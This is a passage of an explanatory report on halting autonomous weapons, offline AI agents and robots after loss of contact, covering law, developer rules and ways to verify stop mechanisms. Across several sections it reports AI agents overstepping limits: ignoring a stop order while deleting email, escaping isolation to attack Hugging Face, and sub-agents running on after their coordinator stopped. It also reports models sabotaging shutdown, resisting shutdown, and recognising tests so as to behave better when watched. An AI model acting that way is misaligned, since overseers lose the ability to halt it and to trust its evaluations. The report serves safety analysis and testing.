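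The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review because an operator supervises them. These include weapons that defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles and, since 2023, deployed uncrewed vehicles. They may attack only equipment, and the operator must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. Jamming can remove that ability during an attack, and the directive has no specific rule for when this happens. Among the exempt weapons, one that defends an uncrewed boat far from its operator is the most likely to face this problem.

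The 2023 wording may not last. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum that also limits vendors' power to disable military AI, gave the department 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed in September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for an update and warned that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The department could restore the 2012 sentence without settling that disagreement, because the sentence depends on whether a person had selected the target before the link failed, which people can check in a log whatever they call the weapon. The senior review would remain for weapons that need to go beyond what the sentence allows.

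### The talks in Geneva

An international rule is at least two years away. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests a large majority in favour. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

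The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, tracked changes to the draft through the last night. The proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that proposal. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

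According to Jurist, a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The missing words matter especially for jammed weapons because a promise to respect existing law leaves each country to decide how long a weapon may search alone, whereas a restriction could set a figure, as the mine rules did. The experts could still propose a maximum search time after loss of contact. This might be easier to agree on than a definition of human control, because engineers can test it and it doesn't prevent a drone from finishing an attack its pilot started. Inspectors would find the limit harder to check, since an army can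 change it in software after they leave.

Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to negotiate outside the convention. States negotiated the 1997 mine ban that way after the convention's consensus rule had kept them from going further. Supporters could move faster without the United States and Russia, but the treaty wouldn't bind either country.

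## Who can stop a software agent that runs offline?

While a software agent runs on an offline laptop, no message from outside can stop it, and often only the person at the laptop can. Software agents are also harder to keep track of than the machines covered by weapons treaties. Armies buy those machines and can count them, but anyone with the right file can run an agent on a laptop without telling anybody.

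### Agents that need no network

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers its developer set by training it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, which needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop has. The file is roughly 14 gigabytes, so copying it to a USB drive at 100 megabytes a second takes less than two and a half minutes. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it could not revoke access to such a model after releasing it.

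Smaller models run on phones, and since 2025 Apple has let iPhone apps use an on-device language model without a connection. Models can also run on robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device, announced in June 2025, runs on a two-armed robot and turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. It suits places with a poor connection or none, and developers can teach it a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations.

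A model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, lets a model read files, run commands and start jobs at set times on its owner's computer. It works with either an online model or downloaded weights. With downloaded weights, it needs no network for tasks that involve only local files.

### Who can reach the switch

A developer has the most control over a model that it hosts. Perez reports that on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them, Fable 5, did not return worldwide until 1 July. If people had been running downloaded copies, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop.

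| System | Person at the machine | Absent owner | Developer | Outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on an offline phone | Closes the app or turns off the phone | Cannot stop it | Must wait until the phone goes online and installs an update | Cannot stop it before the battery runs out |
| Offline robot with its own model | Presses the stop button, if it has one | Has to send someone | Cannot stop it, unless its licence expires | Cannot stop it before the battery runs out |
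| Agent with downloaded weights on an office computer | Ends the program or cuts the power | Has to send someone | Cannot stop it | The electricity company could cut off the building |
| Agent that holds its own passwords on a rented server | Data-centre staff can turn off the server | There may be no owner | May have locked itself out | The hosting company and the account providers can cut it off |
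| Copies on unknown machines | Can stop one copy, if they notice it | Cannot find them all | Cannot find them all | Cannot find them all |

For the copies in the last row, nobody can stop the whole activity, even though somebody could stop each copy.

Being near the machine can matter even when the agent is online. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, said that the agent OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails even though she had told it to ask first. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

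Not everyone near a machine can stop it. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child. The child has no account and doesn't understand the system, and the oven has no mechanical switch. An escalator is safer in this respect because anyone can stop it with the red button.

### Ending a program and ending the activity

On a personal computer, an agent is one or more running programs, called processes. Ending a process takes a second, but the agent's work can continue afterward in several ways.

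A stopped process may start again. Many computers run a supervising program that restarts important software whenever it stops, because the usual cause is a crash. An agent may also have scheduled jobs that will run even after it has stopped, such as a script that the operating system runs at two every morning.

An agent may rely on other agents for part of its job. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that prepares a financial report by asking a second agent to collect company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. Stopping the first agent leaves the other three at work, perhaps on other people's computers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in large networks of agents it becomes hard to tell who is accountable, and that central oversight may not be possible. Deochake saw the same problem on a small scale when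 sub-agents in a test kept working after their coordinator had stopped.

The agent may also have copies. Suppose there are 100, and the owner has an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a surviving copy can replicate, the owner has to start over.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, makes the useful point that it may be impossible to end every copy of an agent, even though ending a single process is trivial. The dates in the title are one newsletter writer's forecast. In most cases a person would have made the copies, as Hetzscholdt judged in September that no leading model could yet replicate itself from start to finish. The main obstacles were identity checks and staying in place once installed, more than a lack of ability.

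A halted agent, as Perez puts it, leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. For an agent on an office computer, that could mean these steps:

1. Put any attached equipment into a safe state, for example by lowering a robot's arm.
2. Disconnect the network, so that the agent can't hand out more work.
3. Turn off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs, using an account that the agent can't control.
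4. End the agent's processes, or cut the power if they come back.
5. From another device, revoke the agent's passwords and cancel the tasks it has delegated.
6. Save the logs and look for other copies before anyone restarts the agent.

If someone is in danger and a sudden stop is safe, cutting the power should come first. The owner should still do the remaining steps before turning the computer back on, because the scheduled jobs will restart when it does.

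### What revoked passwords can and cannot stop

An agent needs credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, to send email, spend money or use a cloud service. The owner can revoke them through the service without contacting the agent. Even if the agent has been out of contact for weeks, the service will reject its next login attempt.

An organisation under attack by an agent can also block it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it couldn't shut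 down agents it hadn't identified.

Closing all of an agent's online accounts does not stop it from acting locally. It can still delete files, run a machine connected by cable or change settings on other computers in the building. Some local devices check a digital pass without contacting a central server, so they accept it until it expires. A robot could keep opening a warehouse door all afternoon after its owner revoked its pass, unless someone also updated the door.

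Hetzscholdt recommends that an agent's weights, credentials, money, computing power and network access each be revocable separately, so that if one control fails, another may work. This is good advice for an online agent. But an agent that works only on local files can do without money, online credentials or a network, so the only controls left are over its weights and the computer it runs on.

### An agent whose makers locked themselves out

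Some developers have deliberately given up their ability to intervene. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, a research group that works on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave an AI agent sole control of its social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet for a fixed period. They used a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. A program inside it replaced the account passwords with ones no person had seen and created the wallet's key. The hardware produced a signed statement of which program was running, so outsiders could check that the developers had kept no way in.

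The agent was less independent than this suggests. Secure hardware prevents the computer's owner from reading or altering a program, but not from switching the computer off. The social network could also have closed the account. The developers had temporarily given up the power to make the agent post something or to spend its money, and they had arranged to recover the accounts when the period ended.

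Supporters of such agents want independence that others can verify. If an agent holds the stakes of a bet or runs an auction, the participants would like proof that its makers can't influence the result. If an agent publishes leaked documents, threats can't force its makers to reveal a password they don't have. The makers might feel safer too.

The main objection is that nobody can correct the agent when it goes wrong. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), which draws on interviews with people working on such projects, describes a tension between removing people from control and relying on language models that still make things up. Courts might hold whoever launched the agent responsible for the damage, but ordering that person to stop it is useless if they have no way to do so. Perez cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that AI agents could end up like space junk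 if nobody settles who has the authority to turn them off.

This has already gone wrong with a much simpler program. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. Nobody could repair the program, but its rules made the attacker wait several weeks before withdrawing the money. In that time, most Ethereum users agreed to rewrite the shared ledger and undo the theft. They were lucky to have the delay, and even so, rewriting the ledger split Ethereum into two currencies.

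An agent is credibly independent only if nobody can secretly steer it, but someone can still have the power to halt it. A stop unit that can only halt the agent, and that publishes a notice whenever someone uses it, would leave an auction fair. Coercion is a harder objection to answer, because a halt is enough for a government that wants to silence a publisher. Dividing the stop unit's key among people in several countries would help, as long as they could still agree quickly in an emergency.

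An agent that earns money could also keep operating if any one supplier cut it off. Hetzscholdt points out that new payment systems let agents pay for their own computing. If one hosting company turned off its server, the agent could rent another, as long as it had kept a copy of itself elsewhere and could pass the next company's identity checks.

### Private tools and product recalls

Many people run a model offline for ordinary reasons. A doctor can ask about a patient, or a lawyer about a client, without sending the details to a company. A model on the user's own computer also keeps working when its developer raises prices, changes its policies or closes.

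Companies have disabled products that people had paid for. In 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' e-readers because the seller had no right to publish it. In December 2024, Embodied, the maker of an $800 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost two models because of a dispute they had no part in. A remote stop in a private tool would give a company, or a government that can pressure it, this kind of power over people's own computers.

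The case for recall is that a developer may discover a danger after release. An agent might wipe the wrong files on a certain date, or a robot's model might fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair. When car manufacturers discover such faults, they write to owners and ask them to take the car to a garage. This practice is widely accepted, but some owners do not respond, even when the repair is free.

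The value of a partial recall depends on the danger. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 95% of them delete it when the developer asks. If the danger is a flaw that causes accidents, there will be about 95% fewer accidents. If the danger is that someone could use the model to design a pathogen, the recall achieves almost nothing, because that person would be among the 5,000 who kept it. A remote switch wouldn't help much either, since anyone who has the weights can remove the software that responds to it.

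When a tool mainly affects its user, the user's interest should come first. The developer can send a signed warning, which the program displays when it next goes online, and let the user decide whether to stop it. For a robot that works among other people, the law can require owners to act on a recall and fine those who don't. The developer of a model that could help someone kill thousands has to decide whether that risk is acceptable before publishing the weights, because no recall would reach the people who would misuse it.

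### When a local stop is enough

A switch on the machine works without a communications link, which every remote method needs. On most personal computers, holding down the power button for several seconds cuts the power even if the software doesn't respond.

The switch has to be something the agent can't alter, such as a power button, because an agent that can run commands can usually edit a shutdown script. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Most were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown only about 16% of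 the time, so the higher figure is a poor guide to everyday use.

Attackers can also reprogram software stops. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to alter the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

People also need to know that the switch exists and that they may use it. After the death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the emergency buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty the first time. This is only one case, but a sign and a short campaign cost little.

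The power button is enough to stop an offline writing assistant on a laptop, since the user is present and any damage stays on the laptop. It isn't enough for a warehouse robot at night, because nobody is there to press it. It also comes too late for an agent that trades shares or deletes records faster than a person can follow, and it doesn't stop tasks the agent has already passed to other machines. Owners of these systems need preset limits, permissions that expire automatically, or a person on duty. The pumping station falls between these cases, because a button in the pump house reliably stops the pumps, but someone has to drive several hours to press it.

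### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty to make AI stoppable. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider of a high-risk system must let the people who oversee it intervene or interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and safety components in a water supply, so the clause could cover the pumping station's agent. The Act excludes military systems and places no duties on people using AI for purely personal purposes. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

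The clause doesn't mention loss of contact. A button on the machine is enough if the person overseeing it works beside it. If that person is in another city and the link fails, the wording suggests that the provider must offer something more, but doesn't specify what. The EU's machinery rules are clearer because they prohibit an autonomous machine from operating while its supervisory function is inactive. Perez adds that the AI Act requires that people be able to halt a system, but doesn't settle who may order a halt or on what evidence.

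The United States has no equivalent law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require some companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. U.S. Congress records list it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. It would apply to a company only if:

- the AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop,
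- the company gives others access to it through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and
- the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take action, up to a full shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), this power covers AI that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must first determine that an incident has already occurred, but broader in that the incident need not have hurt anyone. Incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, a step towards copying itself.

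The bill has no provision for loss of contact or offline copies. It would not cover someone running downloaded weights on a laptop, and it probably would not cover a company that publishes weights without hosting the model. A company that both publishes weights and hosts the model could cut off its online users but not the people with copies, and the bill doesn't make clear whether that counts as being able to shut the model down. Officials could later settle this either way, because the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that a capable model might copy itself across the internet before anyone used the switch.

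Few other laws go even this far. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. Where nobody stopped fraud, deepfakes or biased scoring in the incident records described earlier, the obstacle was mostly legal, because someone could often have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. When an agent runs offline, people may have neither the authority to stop it nor a way to do so.

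Perez proposes a duty to keep the ability to stop an agent at every site where a halt is possible, and emergency powers over the companies that provide its infrastructure. This would work well for agents in the cloud. For an agent on a private laptop, the only such company may be the electricity supplier, and cutting off a household's power to stop one program would be drastic.

### What developers tell their models

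Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Training builds these rules into the model's weights, so they could affect an offline copy that no company can reach.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes the company's approach to shaping its models' behaviour, called for a shutdown timer on long autonomous tasks. The model must stop by a set time unless someone explicitly renews its permission. A language model has no clock of its own and gets the time only from other software, so that software should enforce the deadline too.

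OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The shutdown timer may not have survived this revision, so anyone who relies on it should check the current text. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes a new section that requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. Models also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work, which matters for an agent with sub-agents. Users can now override the rule on controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little difference in practice.

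Supporting a shutdown is a good rule for a model that receives the order, but it doesn't cover what the model should do when no order can reach it.

Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude models should not undermine legitimate efforts to correct or shut them down, or escape human control by copying themselves. The constitution also covers two situations close to loss of contact. If Claude notices that no human is aware a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek human attention. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive. The second rule is especially relevant offline, because Anthropic doesn't offer the weights for download, so an unknown copy on a private computer would probably be stolen, though the thief could try to hide this from the model. Neither rule sets a time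 limit, so a model with no human contact for a month has to judge whether anyone still knows about its work.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that couldn't get an approval it needed would therefore have to give up the task, which is a sensible default for office work but a poor one for running a ventilator. The draft has not shaped any model yet, since Microsoft plans to start using a revised version in 2027.

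These rules are weakest for the models that are hardest to reach. A company can train a model to accept shutdown, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo much of that training with a few more hours of training. The owner of an offline agent therefore shouldn't count on the developer's rules to stop it.

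## How could each behaviour be verified?

Anyone can check within a minute that a machine stops when a person beside it presses a button. Checking what it does after losing contact is harder, because by then nobody may be able to watch it. Testers can simulate a loss of contact while watching, but the result is useful only if the machine would do the same when it is really alone, and an AI agent may be able to tell a test from a real loss of contact.

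### Sending orders at random moments

To find out whether a machine listens, testers can mix genuine stop orders with messages that it should ignore. For the pumping station, the mixture might look like this:

| Message | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Genuine order at normal strength | Stop within the stated delay |
| Genuine order at the weakest signal the designers allow for | Stop within the stated delay |
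| Order with a forged signature or one altered bit | Keep running and log the attempt |
| Copy of an order the station has already obeyed | Keep running |
| Genuine order that testers blocked, recorded and sent after it expired | Keep running |
| Genuine order for a different station | Keep running |
| No message, while the receiver's power goes off and on | Keep running |

Test orders should arrive at random moments because some faults depend on timing. Suppose a drone ignores orders for 1% of each mission, while it switches between radios. An engineer who always sends the test order five minutes after take-off may never discover this. A hundred orders sent at random moments would have a 63% chance of revealing it. Testers should also send orders at moments likely to cause trouble, such as during a restart or in the minute after the drone has begun its default behaviour.

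US missile and drone ranges already run tests of this kind on the receivers that destroy runaway vehicles. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires that a receiver not produce a command when someone repeatedly switches its power on and off, when it picks up only noise, or when part of a command is missing. It must also keep working despite strong signals on other frequencies. The older, tone-based type of receiver has a separate check signal that makes it report to its operators without triggering anything. The numbered test messages described earlier could do the same job at the pumping station.

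### Comparing reports with an independent record

To test signalling, testers need a record that the machine can't influence. At the pumping station, they could attach a flow meter with its own memory and battery to the outlet pipe, then compare its readings with the station's reports. The most useful comparisons come from faults that the testers create. If they bypass a relay so that one pump keeps running after a stop order, the stop unit should acknowledge the order but not report that the pumps have stopped. If the station sends both messages, it is reporting the action it attempted rather than the measured result.

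To check that a vehicle keeps radio silence, testers place a sensitive receiver nearby. It should pick up nothing from the vehicle until the silence ends.

Software agents need an independent record too. In the benchmark that measured interruption failure, Jia and colleagues logged each agent's tool calls separately from what the agent wrote. To find unsafe episodes, they used both a count of forbidden tool calls and an AI judge that read the whole episode. The two methods agreed in roughly 81–85% of episodes, depending on the judge. In the categories about supervision, which include interruption, the judges usually found more failures than the count did. An agent that has been ordered to stop can carry on using permitted tools, so testers need a full record of what it did after the order, not just an alarm for forbidden actions.

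### Cutting the link without warning

To test default behaviour, testers cut the link without warning and measure how long it takes until independent instruments show that the machine is in a safe state. Private jamming is illegal in most countries, so they usually have to work in a shielded room or disconnect the antenna. They should try several kinds of loss:

- both directions fail at once,
- the machine can still transmit but not receive,
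- the link comes and goes every few seconds,
- old messages keep arriving after the real sender has stopped, and
- satellite navigation fails at the same time.

The Range Commanders Council warns of faults that keep a vehicle from recognising that it has lost its command signal, so its fail-safe never starts. A modem that repeats the last message it received could cause this, and old messages are easy to overlook.

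The delay is also longest when the link is cut just after a renewal, so testers who cut it an hour before the lease expires will greatly underestimate how long the machine can take to stop. At the pumping station, a full test of the 72-hour lease takes three days. Testers could run many more tests by shortening the lease to 72 minutes, but they should run some at full length to catch faults that build up slowly, such as a memory that fills on the second day. They should also let each default run to its end, since a drone can detect the loss correctly and then, like the Fire Scout, fly the wrong way.

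### How many successful tests are enough?

Let R be a machine's reliability, meaning the chance that it responds correctly in any one test. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is Rⁿ. To show a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, testers need enough tests that a machine at exactly that level would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R).

For R = 0.99, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 tests. The last column below applies the formula to the pumping station, where each test of the full lease takes three days.

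| Reliability to show | Tests without a failure | Time at three days a test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 87 days |
| 99% | 299 | 2.5 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 25 years |

Testing a single pumping station therefore can't demonstrate a reliability of 99.9%, which the 1996 mine rules also demand after 120 days. Parts of the station are much easier to test. The Range Commanders Council allows its digital receivers no more than one error in 10,000 messages. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29,956 messages without an error, or about ten minutes of testing at roughly 20 milliseconds per message.

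Showing 99% reliability takes 299 tests without a failure, or 473 if testers decide beforehand to allow one. If they instead repair the machine after a failure and start again, it could pass by luck even if the repair didn't improve it. A machine with a reliability of exactly 99% has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests in one attempt, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The test report should therefore include the number of failed attempts.

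The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running the same program 299 times in the same conditions mostly repeats one test. Testing 299 identical machines doesn't help much, because they share any software fault. According to *GURU* (2026), which proposes a way to automate safety-critical engineering, experience in nuclear plants shows that shared software faults are the main reason to fear that several digital safeguards will fail together. The established defence is to build the safeguards to different designs.

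Both assumptions are even harder to justify for a learned system. Its behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, so nobody can list in advance which differences between situations matter. An engineer can inspect a simple timer and see that the weather doesn't affect it, but a neural network may respond differently to a small change in lighting or wording. If 299 tests cover only ten kinds of situation, they are weak evidence about an eleventh. Drawing test conditions at random from records of past outages would help, but most owners have few such records, and none of outages that an enemy has yet to devise.

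### Models that recognise tests

An AI agent may behave differently in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. Researchers usually measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which is which. They summarise the answers in a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

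In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

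Chinese models can also recognise safety tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within months they had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of their US counterparts. Neo Research, the lab behind the finding, tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

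These scores show what models can do when asked directly, not whether they think about tests without being asked or act differently when they do. But models sometimes notice tests unprompted. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-research test while taking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model remarked too often that it was in a test.

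The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. For the later Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique that includes these figures, points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

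*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment tested only one added sentence in an artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it shows how a test can become less trustworthy from one version of a model to the next.

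For simulated disconnection, even a modest tendency to behave differently in tests could be enough to spoil the result. Suppose an agent ignores 5% of stop orders in real use, but recognises 90% of tests and always obeys in those. It will fail only 0.5% of its tests. Its chance of passing 299 in a row, and so being certified as 99% reliable when its real figure is 95%, is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. If it couldn't recognise tests, it would have almost no chance of passing all 299.

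A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences. But such a model would still be dangerous if it mistook a real outage for a simulation.

A simulation of lost contact is likely to contain clues that it is a test, such as an inbox with no history or a clock that doesn't match the weather. The best remedy is to cut a real machine's link during its normal work, because missing messages look the same whoever caused them. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signals associated with being tested, and its safety-related behaviour changed. Testers who have the model's weights could therefore run each disconnection twice, once with those signals suppressed, and compare the results. For a closed model, only the developer could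 do this.

### A stop unit can't recognise a test

Owners can avoid much of this problem by relying less on the agent. A timer and a relay behave the same in a test as in real use because they cannot detect the difference. If a stop unit can halt the machine whatever the agent does, testers can concentrate on the stop unit and assume the agent might do anything.

A stop unit that only cuts the power isn't enough for a machine that can't safely stop at once. For these machines, engineers can use runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-checked controller takes over from a complex one when the machine nears a limit. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a collision-avoidance system for fighter jets. If a jet is about to hit the ground, the system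 takes over and performs a fixed manoeuvre: it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

At the pumping station, runtime assurance might work like this:

1. The AI agent proposes a speed for each pump.
2. A monitor checks the water levels, the river gauge, and the time since the last renewal.
3. If everything is within limits, the pumps follow the agent's proposal.
4. If not, a switch hands control to a simple program that pumps between two fixed levels.
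5. When the lease expires, that program closes the valves in a safe order.

The owner needs strong evidence about the monitor, the switch and the simple program, but not about the agent. In some designs, even the backup can be hard to check. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. Roughly, the system tests each plan before acting on it and keeps the last plan that passed in case the next one fails. In a simulation, this prevented collisions among F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

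Most systems of this kind protect against immediate physical dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly checks for collisions, leaving the road and unsafe manoeuvres, and proposes also checking whether a vehicle can still avoid restricted areas and finish within its remaining budget. A disconnected machine needs rules of this second type, because a drone whose monitor prevents collisions but doesn't check the lease could fly safely for hours after its permission lapsed.

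An agent can also do harm without crossing any limit the monitor checks. If the pumping agent slowly wears out the pumps by repeatedly switching them on and off, every reading may stay within bounds until a pump breaks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime checks as a complement to testing and verification, since no method used before release can guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers expected.

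### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design follows a rule in every possible case, not just in the cases someone tested. It suits lost-link logic, which is usually small. A model of the pumping station's logic might have four modes (normal, restricted, shutting down and stopped) and a counter for the hours since the last renewal, from 0 to 73. It would also need three yes-or-no facts: whether the link works, whether the river is in flood, and whether a stop order has arrived. That makes 4 × 74 × 8 = 2,368 combinations to check.

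A program called a model checker can follow every sequence of events through these combinations. It could check that the station always begins to shut down at 72 hours and never loses a stop order. If a rule can fail, the checker produces a sequence of events that breaks it. For example, it might find that the station discards an order that arrives at the moment the station switches to restricted mode. Testers sending orders at random might need millions of attempts to hit that moment.

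Researchers have applied the method to real designs. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes work from 2011 in which Webster and colleagues checked a model of an uncrewed aircraft's control system against aviation rules, such as the rule that an aircraft must not taxi without permission. The proof is about the model, so it applies to the aircraft only to the extent that the model matches it.

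In *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System*, Becker, Neumair and colleagues (2015) built a parachute unit for small drones and verified all the code that runs on its microprocessor. Their method, bounded model checking, turns the program and a rule into one logical formula, then searches for any input that would break the rule within a fixed number of steps. To keep the formula manageable, they replaced parts of the code with simpler versions. If a simpler version allows more behaviour than the original, the search may raise false alarms, but it won't miss a fault. They believed theirs was the first such recovery system to pass formal verification.

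The proof covers only the drone's software. A torn parachute, a flat battery, a faulty sensor or a defective microprocessor could still make the drone hit the ground hard. Similarly, proving that the pumping station's program sends the command to close a valve doesn't show that the valve can move.

A proof also can't show that the designers chose the right rule. The Global Hawk's logic might well have passed a proof that it obeys every termination signal, but the logic had no rule to ignore signals meant for other aircraft. Someone other than the designers should therefore review the list of rules, preferably against a record of past accidents.

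### How test ranges certify a termination system

The standard for US test ranges is a useful model for certifying stop units, partly because the range's own safety staff, not the vehicle's builders, decide whether a termination system meets it. The safety staff also control the system during the flight. A builder who can't meet a requirement has to apply for a waiver and explain how much risk the waiver would add.

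The Range Commanders Council requires a reliability of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, but nobody has to destroy 2,995 missiles to show it. The standard counts the requirement as met if the system follows the design rules, the components pass their tests, and the complete system passes checks before the flight. The rules include these:

- The termination system must work even if other systems on the vehicle fail.
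- With a few exceptions, such as antennas, no single fault may disable it.
- Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination.
- The software may have no hidden features, and an independent team must verify it before approval and again after any change.
- Test units of most electronic components must survive at least 24 temperature cycles between −34°C and 71°C.
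- A manufacturer that moves production, or interrupts it for more than three years, must have its components qualified again.

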